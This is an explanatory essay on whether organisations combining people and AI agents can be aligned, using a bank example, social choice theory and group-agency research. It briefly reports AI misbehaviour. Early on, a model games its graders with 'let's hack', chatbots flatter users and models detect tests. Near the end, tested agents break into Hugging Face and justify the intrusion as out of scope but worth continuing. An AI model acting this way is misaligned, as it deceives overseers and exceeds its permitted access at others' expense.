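# Aligning groups of humans and AI systems compared with aligning a single AI system

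## What is being compared?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people want them to. Most of this work deals with one system at a time. For example, a company trains a model, then checks whether it does what the company or the customer using it intended. But AI systems now do much of their work inside firms, agencies and ministries, where several people and programs contribute to a decision. The same question applies to the organization as a whole. Does it act for the people it is meant to serve, and is that harder to achieve than aligning a single AI system?

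### Aligning one AI system

Alignment is how well a system's actions serve the intentions or interests of those it is meant to serve. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes the problem as making an AI system behave well by the values of some other entity, which could be a person, an institution or all of humanity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, observes that in practice scientists still mostly cannot say what goals or values today's models have, if they have any, so current work is in effect about behaviour.

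The phrase "intentions or interests" leaves open which of the two an AI system should follow. People can want it to follow their instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values, and these can conflict. For example, a customer who asks for a loan may be better off without it. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, adds that the target has to be fixed in advance. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, and transformers went on to do great harm decades later. Anyone who judges by outcomes alone would have to call that system misaligned, although it did what its makers wanted and nobody could have foreseen the harm. Courts avoid this mistake in negligence cases by judging conduct on what a person could have known at the time. Organisations should be judged with the same caution, since losing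 money in a recession does not by itself show that a bank has betrayed its owners.

A system's principal is the person or group whose intentions or interests it is meant to serve. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, describes three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, operators (mostly businesses that build products on the model) and users. An airline, for instance, may tell its customer-service assistant not to discuss the weather even if a passenger asks. Anthropic wants the model to comply, as a new employee would, on the assumption that the airline does not want to seem to be predicting delays. Claude should also take account of people who are not principals. If it negotiates for one person against another, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

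An AI agent is an AI system that plans towards a goal, carries out tasks of many steps and acts on its surroundings, for example by changing files, using websites or handing work to other agents, with little or no human oversight. It usually has a language model at its core, which developers align in roughly three stages. They first write a specification, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. They then train the model towards it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's replies, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of reply they rate highly. In Anthropic's method, the model also critiques and revises its own answers using the written principles, which reduces the reliance on human raters (Fortune, 2026). Finally, the developers test the model with standard sets of tasks and with prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour,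 and they monitor the system once it is in use. Casper and colleagues use two engineering terms for this checking. Verifying a system means showing that it meets its specification, while validating it means showing that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the user, the developer or society. A chatbot that meets its specification can still do damage if the specification is bad.

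A single system fails when what it does differs from what its principal wanted. Critch and Krueger quote an early example from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1960 described a bottle factory owner who programs the factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles. This is now called reward hacking. Casper and colleagues cite a model that found flaws in how its trainers scored its programming work, wrote "let's hack", and passed the tests without solving the problems. Training on user approval has also taught chatbots to pander to their users' opinions. Some models can detect when they are being tested, which makes good test results harder to trust.

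All of this belongs to single-system alignment, which means aligning one AI system with its principal while taking the rest of the world as given.

### Several people, several systems

A composite is an organised collection of people, AI systems or both whose joint decisions have effects that no member produces alone. An institution is a lasting composite with roles and rules, such as a corporation, a ministry or a court. These definitions leave open whether any composite is also a group agent, with beliefs and goals of its own that help to explain what it does.

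A composite can consist entirely of AI agents. An AI organization is a group of AI agents with assigned roles that communicate and work towards one goal. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built one modelled on a consulting firm. Its agents had jobs such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern, and they emailed one another until a communication director wrote up the proposal for the client.

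Critch and Krueger classify these arrangements by the number of humans and the number of AI systems, in that order. They treat the relation between the two as delegation, in which people hand a task to AI systems.

| Delegation | Example | Composite? |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single | A programmer asks one assistant to fix a bug | No |
| Single/multi | A client gives a business problem to the AI consultancy of Shen and colleagues | Yes: the agents form an AI organization |
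| Multi/single | A hiring committee ranks applicants with the help of one AI system | Yes: the committee and the system choose together |
| Multi/multi | A bank's managers and loan officers decide on loans with several AI agents | Yes |

The last three cells hold composites only where the members are organised to decide something together. The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share prices in the United States plunged and largely recovered within the hour, was as multi/multi as anything could be. Critch and Krueger attribute it to the trading algorithms of competing firms reacting to one another. But those firms had no common task and made no joint decision, so the market was the surroundings in which composites acted and was not one itself. (Usage varies here. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, count markets as institutions, along with companies, states and professional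 bodies.)

The word "single" is also imprecise. Critch and Krueger count a whole institution as one human stakeholder if it is organised and unified enough for an AI system to deal with it as if it were a person. They also use "AI system" for any collection of one or more automated decision-making units. Which cell a case belongs in therefore depends on the observer's position. To the company that sells it software, a bank is one customer with one product, which is single/single delegation. To someone inside the bank, dozens of people with different aims are working with several agents. Critch and Krueger leave it as an open research question when an institution can be treated as one stakeholder. The answer matters because treating the bank as one person assumes that its members already share the same aims.

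Critch and Krueger also argued that single/single delegation does not last long once the AI system is powerful. Outsiders will want a share in controlling it. Its creators may have been united while building it, but they can disagree over what to do with it. They also have strong commercial reasons to sell copies, and rival laboratories have strong reasons to reproduce what it can do. Critch and Krueger did not claim to know whether people would cope with the resulting mix of many stakeholders and many AI systems. As a hopeful example, they cited the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against ozone-destroying chemicals that governments signed in 1987, only 14 years after scientists had discovered the damage. As warnings, they cited the flash crash and the First World War, in which generals had machine guns and mustard gas before they had suitable tactics. They concluded that the technical problems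 of multi/multi delegation should be studied before anyone needs the solutions.

### A bank as an example

Suppose a regional bank uses three AI agents to process mortgage applications. One collects the documents and checks the applicant's income, another estimates the chance of default, and a third proposes an interest rate and drafts the letter. A loan officer reads their work and approves or refuses the loan. A manager sets the officers' targets and decides how much risk the bank will take. The owners want the bank to earn money for years to come, and the results affect borrowers, depositors and taxpayers. Through its individual loans, the bank as a whole decides which neighbourhoods get credit and at what price, although no single person or agent makes that decision.

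One task Shen and colleagues gave their AI consultancy was to increase a regional bank's market presence and profit margins. They based it on the real case of Countrywide Financial, an American lender that had pursued the same aim through discriminatory lending and paid a settlement for it.

The bank's alignment can fail in at least four places:

- Between the AI agents and the loan officer. The default estimate may be wrong in a way the officer cannot see. Or training may have rewarded the kind of confident summary that officers like, so that the missing payslip goes unmentioned.
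- Between the loan officer and the manager. An officer whose bonus depends on the number of loans signed has a reason to pass doubtful applications and keep quiet about the doubts.
- Between the manager and the owners. A manager can meet this year's target with loans that will go bad after the manager has left for another job.
- Between the bank and society. The agents, officers and managers may all serve the owners faithfully while the bank profits by charging some borrowers more than their risk justifies.

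Economists have long studied the troubles between officer, manager and owners as the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting a delegate with different aims or better information to act for the principal. The main difference here is that some of the delegates are programs. The trouble between the bank and society is a different kind of problem, because the borrowers never gave the orders. Direct alignment is alignment with whoever operates a system, and social alignment is alignment with everyone the system affects. Edelman and colleagues point out that an AI system that does exactly what its organisation intends can still lead to bad outcomes if the organisation's goals conflict with those of other people and institutions.

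Calling a system "aligned" is therefore incomplete without saying with whom. Suppose the officer tells the pricing agent to quote higher rates in certain postcodes and the agent refuses. The agent has failed the officer but quite possibly served the borrowers. Whether it has served the owners depends on whether they would have risked a lawsuit for the extra income.

### Who has pressed the question

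Critch and Krueger wrote in 2020 that most technical work on catastrophic risks from AI dealt with single/single delegation. Jan Kulveit's research group in Prague, Alignment of Complex Systems, later took up a related programme. In a May 2024 podcast interview, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan introduced Kulveit's subject as the mathematics of complex systems that contain both humans and AIs. The group uses the term "alignment interfaces" for the boundaries where two systems with different goals meet, and the four places in the bank are examples. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has been looking for a "scale-free" theory of agency that would apply to the parts of a single mind as well as to large groups. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?*, an entry in an online survey of AI safety research, lists Ngo and Kulveit among those who want to treat AI-assisted institutions and even economic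 systems as things to align. It estimates that the whole effort amounts to the equivalent of five to ten full-time researchers.

More people have brought institutions into alignment research since 2025, but they mean different things by it. Some want to use institutions to keep AI agents in order. *Alignment is social* observes that human societies get self-interested people to behave well towards others by classifying conduct as acceptable or unacceptable, not by giving everyone the same preferences. *Institutional AI* (2026) similarly proposes a "governance graph" of rules for AI agents, arguing that human ratings of a model's replies may not be enough in the long run. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) also recommends boundaries, rules and feedback that people keep revising, and abandons the idea of solving alignment once and for all.

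Edelman and colleagues instead want to align institutions and the AI systems inside them, at the same time, with what people value. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) falls somewhere in between. It offers seven design principles for institutions in which AI agents work with one another and increasingly alongside people, and warns that an institution can make its members collectively more capable without directing them to any desirable purpose. Großmann doubts that aligning at the level of the collective removes the problem, since an aligned collective must still deal with other collectives, where the same problem returns.

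This work makes two claims about composites. The first is that, for anyone who wants AI to serve people, aligning the composite is a better-motivated goal than aligning the AI system inside it. The second is that aligning the composite is strictly harder, in the sense that it includes the whole problem of aligning the AI system and adds further problems. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a bank's conduct might matter more than its software's behavior and still be easier to correct.

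## Can a group be aligned or misaligned as a whole?

People often say that a bank is greedy or that a ministry wants to avoid blame. If a bank really has goals, one can ask whether they match those of its owners or of society, as with an AI system. If it has none, calling it misaligned must mean something else or be shorthand for faults in its staff and software.

### When a group counts as an agent

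The philosopher Daniel Dennett counts something as an intentional system if we can make many useful predictions about it by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. He calls making this assumption taking the "intentional stance". People and dogs meet this test, but volcanoes don't, because we can predict them better using physics.

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that firms, courts and states also pass Dennett's test for agency. Economists predict what a firm will do by assuming that it maximises profit, and scholars of the Cold War modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two rational players in a game. Dennett counts anything that passes the test as an agent, but List requires an agent to have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. He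 treats good predictions only as evidence that a group meets these conditions. He thinks this evidence justifies a provisional belief in group agents because social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without assuming that such agents exist, and physicists have the same kind of reason to believe in electromagnetic fields.

The weak point in the argument for group agency is the claim that we cannot avoid describing groups as agents. An economist may write that a firm wants profit only because this is quicker than describing its managers. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts group agency with an account, based on psychologist Michael Tomasello's work, in which individuals synchronise their intentions.

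List does not count every crowd as an agent. Pedestrians on a street are not one, and workers on strike act together but remain separate agents. But the members of a group agent may disagree bitterly about its aims, as long as treating the group as one agent still explains what it does. List also sees a practical reason to recognise group agents. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987, almost 200 people died. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, yet nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that fitted the harm. If the company is an agent, it can be held legally responsible itself.

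List also suggests that a group agent is itself a kind of artificial intelligence, one that runs on people and their rules rather than on computer chips. Organisations that use a lot of technology blur the line between these two kinds of artificial intelligence. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 paper on how AI might come to exceed human abilities, describes fully automated corporations as possible group agents, with beliefs and goals distinct from those of the AI agents inside them.

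Dennett's test leaves open how good the predictions have to be. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) made the test measurable in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They call a group a collective agent to the extent that a simple model that replaces the group with one rational agent correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the members' circumstances or preferences. Even a rock passes as an agent if its supposed goal is one that every outcome satisfies equally, so they look for agents whose behaviour varies with the situation.

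One example from Jørgensen and colleagues is the actor-critic design, a common way to build AI systems that learn from rewards. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action the critic rates highest. The critic's only goal is accurate prediction and the actor's is a high rating, so neither has the reward itself as its goal. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that the pair nevertheless behaves exactly like a single agent that maximises the reward.

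They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all. Each country voted on how much to pollute. The researchers altered the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels from a model that treated each country as one agent. Success depended on the voting rule:

- Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, which charges voters in such a way that honesty pays, the error was 95% smaller than if they had simply predicted no change.
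- When the median voter decided, it was 89% smaller.
- When a randomly drawn citizen decided for the whole country, the model did 9% worse than predicting no change.

This was a proof of concept with conveniently simple preferences, but it suggests that being an agent is a matter of degree and that a group's rules can matter as much as its members.

### Three votes and a contradiction

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) showed that we cannot always determine a group's beliefs by counting up its members' beliefs. Suppose a committee makes the bank's loan decisions. Its three members are the loan officer, the manager and the AI agent that estimates the risk of default. They all agree that the bank should lend if, and only if, the applicant's income is secure (P) and the house is worth enough to cover the loan (Q).

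| | P: income is secure | Q: house covers the loan | P and Q: lend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager | Yes | No | No |
| AI agent | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the discursive dilemma, each member of a group is consistent, but a majority accepts P, a majority accepts Q and a majority rejects "P and Q". Legal scholars first noticed this in courts with several judges, who may find by majority that a contract was valid and that the defendant broke it, but also that the defendant is not liable. A committee split this way over a loan will lend if it votes on the two premises and lets the conclusion follow, but refuse if it votes on the conclusion alone, even though its members' opinions are the same in both cases.

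List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered any procedure that turns the members' judgments into collective judgments and meets three conditions. It must accept every combination of consistent individual views, treat all members alike, and treat all propositions alike, so that the group's answer to each proposition depends only on the votes on that proposition, by the same rule for every proposition. No such procedure can guarantee that the group's judgments will be complete and consistent and will include everything that follows from them.

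Real groups can avoid contradictions by giving something up. They can talk until their views converge enough that the members could stand in a line with, on every proposition, all those in favour on one side and all those against on the other. They can give someone the authority to settle contradictions, as many companies do with their directors. They can give priority to some propositions as premises, but people may disagree about which ones. They can also require a large majority. With three propositions, consistency is certain if each needs more than two thirds of the votes. In the bank's committee of three, that means a unanimous vote, so the committee would decide nothing about this loan.

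With three premises, a group can even do something that every member thinks is wrong. Suppose three workers who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They will do it if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but each premise passes by two votes to one. If the group reasons from the premises it has accepted, it will make the sacrifice, although anyone who had interviewed the workers separately about it would have predicted the opposite.

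The members' opinions and the procedure together still determine what the group decides, but asking the members only about a particular loan is not enough to learn what the group "thinks" about it. The result also does not show that every committee is an agent. A committee that kept contradicting itself would be hard to predict from any set of beliefs and goals, so it would fail Dennett's test.

### Agents within agents

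If a bank is an agent, so perhaps is each of its branches, and so are the people and AI agents who work there. Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, an edited conversation with the AI model Claude, argues that AI safety lacks good mathematics for agents that consist of other agents. Kulveit has three requirements for it:

- Wholes and parts must be the same type of mathematical object. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract fails, because a contract is not an agent and cannot go on to join something larger.
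- The theory must be able to describe real situations, such as conflicts between levels or a whole that gains agency at the expense of its parts.
- The objects must represent beliefs and goals, including goals about other levels. For example, a corporation may want its employees to be more loyal.

The first requirement is attractive because a single definition of alignment could then apply to the pricing agent, the branch and the bank. Kulveit hopes for something like game theory, which gave one mathematical form to ideas that people had found separately in warfare, gambling and board games. He knew of no existing theory that met all three requirements. He also had no satisfactory answer to what makes a collection of agents a real higher-level agent, so in practice he uses Dennett's test.

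Richard Ngo's scale-free theory starts instead from how the parts bargain with each other. In the standard theory of rational choice, a coalition that acts as one rational agent maximises a weighted average of its members' utilities. Ngo's example is Alice and Bob, who each want as much cake as possible. Whoever has more weight in the average gets all the cake. With equal weights, every division is equally good for the coalition, so the slightest change could leave one of them with nothing. Alice and Bob would do better to agree on a procedure, such as "I cut, you choose", that each does best by following honestly. Ngo therefore treats agents as coalitions whose parts compete and cooperate under such procedures. A procedure may have no beliefs or goals of its own, but Ngo conjectures that the prices in an internal prediction market could serve as a coalition's beliefs and the results of an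 internal vote as its goals.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) provides part of the mathematics for this question. It represents an agent by the probabilities it gives to different outcomes, with a higher probability also standing for a stronger preference. A group's probabilities are a weighted geometric average of its members', rescaled to add up to one. The paper examines when joining a group makes every member better off by its own standards. With only two outcomes, two members who differ can never both gain. Suppose one gives a 60% probability to approving a loan and the other gives 80%. Both prefer approval, and the group's probability will fall between theirs, which is better for the first and worse for the second. With three or more outcomes, every member can gain, but for some sets of agents no choice of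 weights achieves this. Lee and colleagues also warn that when an agent fits well into a group, its own parts may not. They built the model for competing tendencies inside a neural network, so applying it to a bank is only an analogy.

A group can also lack agency even when its members have it. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, showed this with a toy model in a review of Kulveit's post. In the model, a decision has intent if some combination of beliefs and preferences makes it the single best choice. Two players each choose heads, tails or a fair coin flip. Suppose both choose to flip.

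Each player's choice to flip a coin can have intent. For example, a player might want the two results to match but believe that the other will respond to heads with tails and to tails with heads. Flipping a coin then gives a match half the time, while choosing heads or tails never does. The pair, treated as one agent, produces each of the four possible results (two heads, two tails, or one of each in either order) a quarter of the time. Whatever the pair might prefer among these results, it could do at least as well by choosing its favourite. Flipping two coins is therefore never the single best choice, so the pair has no joint intent. If both players had chosen heads, the pair would have had joint intent.

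Kosoy was not fully persuaded that hierarchy is the right way to view the matter, and called the model extremely simplistic. But together, the model and the actor-critic pair show that we cannot infer from goals at one level whether there are goals at the next.

### Processes without an agent

Andrew Critch would rather not call such groups agents. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* defines a robust agent-agnostic process as one that tends to play out regardless of which agents carry out which steps. Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if someone distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the people leading the way may change several times during the walk.

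A group of people going to a restaurant could be described as a single agent that wants dinner. Critch grants that this kind of description might lead to interesting research, but thinks that for his purposes it would cause more confusion than it is worth. He would instead look for the control loop that keeps the process on course. His main example is competitive pressure, which in his "Production Web" stories drives companies to automate until humans lose control of the economy, regardless of which jobs or companies are automated first. Thinking in terms of agents leads people to try to give each company or AI system better preferences, while thinking in terms of processes leads them to try to reduce the pressure. Critch considers both approaches necessary and compares the two descriptions to chemistry and biology, which are both true of the human body. He adds that it can be easier to persuade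 the whole group to skip the restaurant than to persuade one person to leave the group.

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, define misalignment in a population of people and AI agents as the probability that two members picked at random have incompatible goals on a given subject. This definition compares pairs of members, so it doesn't treat the group as a single entity. If six of a bank's ten decision-makers want growth, four want safety, and the two goals are incompatible, the score is 48/90, or about 0.53. The same group may have a much lower score on another subject.

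So "misaligned" means different things to different people:

| View | The bank is misaligned if |
|---|---|
| Group agents (List) | its own goals differ from those of its principal |
| Agents within agents (Kulveit) | its goals differ from its principal's, or clash with those of the people and AI agents inside it |
| Agent-agnostic processes (Critch) | something keeps pushing it towards harmful results, whoever works there |
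| Populations (Kierans and colleagues) | its members are likely to have incompatible goals |

The last of these is incomplete, since a bank whose members all agree to cheat its borrowers would count as perfectly aligned. The other three are compatible with defining alignment as how well a system's actions serve somebody's intentions or interests. That definition does not require the system to have goals, so a bank can be misaligned even if it is a philosophical mistake to treat groups as agents. Whether the bank has goals matters more for predicting what it will do next. If a regulator bans one kind of unfair fee, a bank that is in effect pursuing profit will probably find another, whereas a bank that charged the fee only because of an old computer system probably won't.

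### Aligned with whose interests?

Someone who wants to align the bank as a whole has to decide whom to align it with. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) illustrates the difference between direct and social alignment with two cases. In the first, Ted builds a program to screen job applicants and leaves out their race because he wants no racial bias. The program infers race from names, addresses and schools, and discriminates anyway. This is a failure of direct alignment, since Ted did not get what he wanted. In the second, Mark builds a program to keep people on a social network. It succeeds, but it also makes them more politically polarised. Mark finds out and changes nothing. He got what he wanted, so the failure is one of social alignment.

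The distinction also applies to a bank if we treat its owners as the operator. A socially aligned bank may still harm some people. When it wins customers from a rival, the rival suffers, but most societies accept this as a consequence of competition. Korinek and Balwit require only that the balance of benefits and harms be the one society would choose.

This assumes that society, or even a handful of owners, can rank the options. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet found that majority voting may fail to produce a ranking. Suppose the bank has three owners and some spare profit:

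| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 | Pay a dividend | Cut mortgage rates | Open a branch |
| Owner 2 | Cut mortgage rates | Open a branch | Pay a dividend |
| Owner 3 | Open a branch | Pay a dividend | Cut mortgage rates |

Owners 1 and 3 prefer the dividend to lower rates, owners 1 and 2 prefer lower rates to a branch, and owners 2 and 3 prefer a branch to the dividend. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so whatever the manager does, two of the three owners would have preferred another option. If they vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result.

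In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. With at least three options and a finite number of voters (two or more), no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective ranking can meet all these conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The collective ranking compares every pair of options and has no circles in it. If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
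- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how the members rank those two, whatever they think of C.
- There is no dictator, meaning a member whose strict preferences the group always follows.

*Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) strengthens the link between the two results by proving that a rule that meets all of Arrow's other conditions can produce a circular ranking that includes every option.

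Every way of avoiding the theorem's conclusion drops or weakens one of its assumptions. If the options lie along a line, such as higher or lower interest rates, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting produces no circles. Groups can also give points for first, second and third place, which makes the ranking of two options depend on the others. (For the bank's owners this gives a three-way tie.) They can measure how strongly people feel as well as how they rank the options. This could easily break the tie, but someone then has to compare one owner's disappointment with another's, and the owners have a reason to exaggerate. Even with honest measurements, the result depends on whether the group aims for the largest total welfare or the best outcome for whoever is worst off. A group can also draw lots to choose whose preferences count. This is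 fair in one sense, but the result may change with every draw, and the simulated countries of Jørgensen and colleagues resembled agents least under random choice.

Korinek and Balwit prefer an incomplete ranking. People may all agree that A is better than B and C, but disagree about which of B and C is better. An AI system is socially aligned if it never contradicts the part of the ranking that people generally agree on. The same standard can apply to a bank. It must not discriminate by race, but its owners can decide whether to open a branch.

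AI developers also have to combine conflicting judgments, and they often do so without openly choosing a rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, 2026) observes that the usual methods of training on human feedback reduce people's ratings to a single score. These methods treat disagreement as error in measuring one shared truth, when it may be a real difference in values. If the bank uses a model trained this way, some people's disagreements have already been settled in training, and the bank can't easily find out how.

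### When the principal wants inconsistent things

One person can also have conflicting wishes. Someone may want to save money but also want to take a holiday and stop thinking about money. Kulveit calls the difficulty of aligning an AI system with such a person the self-unalignment problem. Korinek and Balwit note that people weigh several values against one another in ways that change over time, so what they do may not fit any single, stable set of preferences.

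The word "aligned" then becomes ambiguous. Suppose the loan committee instructs an AI agent to follow all its majority decisions: the income is secure, the house covers the loan, lend whenever both are true, and do not lend. The agent cannot follow all four, because the first three together require it to lend and the fourth forbids it. Either action could therefore be called aligned or misaligned, and improving the agent would not resolve the conflict.

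The conflict is harder to spot when the decisions are months apart. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If a majority refuses, and the party is also unwilling to borrow, no budget can be consistent with all three votes. An AI system that drafts the budget must either report the contradiction or quietly choose which promise to break. If it chooses quietly, it exercises a political power that nobody meant to give it.

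Kosoy suggests that a good theory of when many agents count as a single agent might partly remove the problem. If a person's conflicting parts together behave like a single agent, an AI system could align with that agent. Kulveit is more interested in how the whole treats its parts. Some people suppress their unwanted desires in a kind of internal dictatorship, while others look for an arrangement that each part can trust. He would like a theory that can describe this difference, and even define what it would mean for a whole to be kind to its parts. With such a theory, an AI system could do more than find out which desire is strongest.

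### Groups in conflict

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, doubts that there is anything above the level of the individual for an AI system to align with. In *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), he considers a household robot that serves two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease, and cannot please them all. He then imagines an AI system that advises a platoon of soldiers. The defence officials who bought it want victory with few avoidable casualties, but it learns from the lieutenant and the sergeants, who have their own careers, families and attitudes to risk. The ordinary soldiers want other things, and the civilians on the battlefield may not have been consulted. Miller thinks most behavioural scientists would strongly doubt that one system could be aligned with all these people at once.

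Some readers replied that he was asking for too much. One proposed that AI systems should follow the orders of the relevant human authority within the limits of international human rights law, or of the strictest legal system in any major country. This would leave most disagreements unresolved, but it would rule out the worst results. Another argued that AI should first make the improvements that would please almost everyone, such as curing cancer.

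Miller answered that even research on extending human life divides people, and that a few groups want humanity to die out. Another reader pointed out that governments often ignore human rights law, so an AI system that followed it strictly would be a drastic change. Still, Miller accepted some common ground. People in most cultures agree that murder is worse than assault, assault worse than theft, and theft worse than voluntary trade. He also liked the idea of looking for shared values in the laws and constitutions that societies have worked out over centuries.

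The replies are stronger for a bank or a ministry than for humanity as a whole, because an organisation is usually accountable to a written mandate. List and Pettit mention trusts that follow a founder's instructions, companies bound by shareholder-approved policies, and public bodies with a specific brief. Neither mandates nor bargains require people to agree on everything. Alice and Bob can both accept "I cut, you choose" while each still wants the whole cake. Rights work similarly. Korinek and Balwit describe them as a common way to record what a society agrees on, while leaving people free to differ about the rest.

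These targets have drawbacks. A mandate may serve the people who wrote it better than the people it affects, and a bargain protects only those who take part in it. Larger groups also tend to agree on less, so there is usually less to align with in a country than in a club. Most people in a town may agree that its bank should not lie to borrowers or turn them away because of their race, but disagree about whether it should charge more to people with insecure jobs. The bank can't use Korinek and Balwit's standard to decide what to charge them until the town, or its government, has settled the question.

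## Why aim at the whole rather than at the AI system alone?

The case for treating the composite as the better-motivated target has four premises:

1. What matters in the end is what happens to people, and an AI system affects people mostly through the organisation that uses it.
2. Organisations already hold much of the world's power, and they will direct the strongest AI systems.
3. An AI system that is perfectly aligned with a badly aligned organisation makes that organisation better at doing the wrong thing.
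4. The alignment problems in and around an organisation affect one another, so a solution to one of them that takes the rest for granted may fail.

If all four hold, anyone who wants AI to serve people should judge success by what the bank does and care about its software mainly as a means to that.

### How AI reaches people

A bank's decision to offer or refuse a mortgage depends only partly on an AI agent's estimate of the applicant's default risk. One bank may refuse a borrower with an 8% chance of default, while another may lend to the same borrower at a slightly higher interest rate. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to align it, and that engineers cannot answer this without institutions.

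But AI systems can also do harm that their organisation never chose. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Großmann quotes output in which one agent described the attack as outside the intended scope, but argued for continuing because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Better goals for OpenAI's managers would not have prevented this, although better containment might have. As AI systems act more independently, more of their effects will be ones that their organisations did not choose.

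The premise about power is easier to defend. Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them, using machines that only ASML produces, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of a proposed treaty on AI. The institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that has worked on alignment since about 2003. Few individuals can pay for leading training runs, whose computation has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, according to an estimate in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

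Older AI abilities spread quickly, though. Forethought estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given standard falls by about two thirds each year, and that the price of running a model at least as good as GPT-3.5 fell 500-fold in less than three years. Large organisations will probably keep the strongest systems, but individuals and small groups soon get abilities that only large organisations had before, and those older abilities may be enough to cause some kinds of harm.

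### A loyal system in a bad organisation

The social network program in Korinek and Balwit's example did what its operator wanted and still harmed society. Edelman and colleagues think trading bots may similarly follow the letter of financial rules while exploiting gaps in them. Suppose, too, that a bank's managers want to charge each borrower the most that person will accept. Loan officers have too little time to do this well, but an AI agent that sets prices as instructed can do it to every applicant.

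Großmann points out that society has often relied on some actions being slow and expensive. Anyone could always send an agency hundreds of comments or applications, but few people had the time. AI can make this easy enough to overwhelm an office built for human correspondents. An AI system can also help a bad organisation without breaking any rule. Großmann imagines a small group of hackers who would normally give up on unfamiliar software. The system explains the software's structure, interprets some logs and adapts some code. Each request is acceptable by itself, but together they make the attack possible.

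How much this matters depends on how badly aligned organisations are. A reader of Douglas's *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory*, an essay on using AI to improve how societies make decisions, thought that many are doing quite well. The US Federal Reserve, for example, basically pursues its goals of maximum employment and stable prices within legal and ethical limits. The reader argued that if an AI system had the Fed's powers and behaved as well as the Fed, people would say that its makers had solved alignment. A faithful AI system would make such an organisation better at doing the right thing.

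An AI system can also refuse to help. Forethought wants developers to decide in advance what a model should do if, for example, the US president gives it an order that may conflict with the Constitution, and how sure it has to be before it refuses. Models that won't help anyone seize power, even by legal means, would restrain a bad government or company. But the developer decides what the model refuses, which gives the developer more influence over the result, so the bank's borrowers then depend partly on how well the developer is aligned.

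### Problems that affect one another

Kulveit's group in Prague made the fourth premise central to its programme in 2022. The group observed that most research focuses on one alignment interface, such as the one between developers and a single AI system, and sets the rest of the world aside. A typical plan is to align the first very powerful AI system with its creators and trust it to deal with politics afterwards. This approach is sensible if the problems at different interfaces are mostly independent, but the group thought there was a good chance that they interact strongly. For example, a system good at modelling and persuading people could change politics, and even relations between countries, however well its makers had aligned it with themselves.

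One way this happens, according to Edelman and colleagues, is that incentives at one level distort values at another. A user of a social network wants meaningful connection. The platform measures this as daily active users, its advertisers as ad impressions and the stock market as quarterly revenue. An engineer who perfectly aligns the recommendation system with the platform's target has aligned it with something the user never wanted. The same can happen to a whole society's goals. When political pressure makes schools concentrate on test scores, voters and parents argue about how to raise the scores, and nobody gets to vote on whether schools should aim for creative or well-rounded citizens instead.

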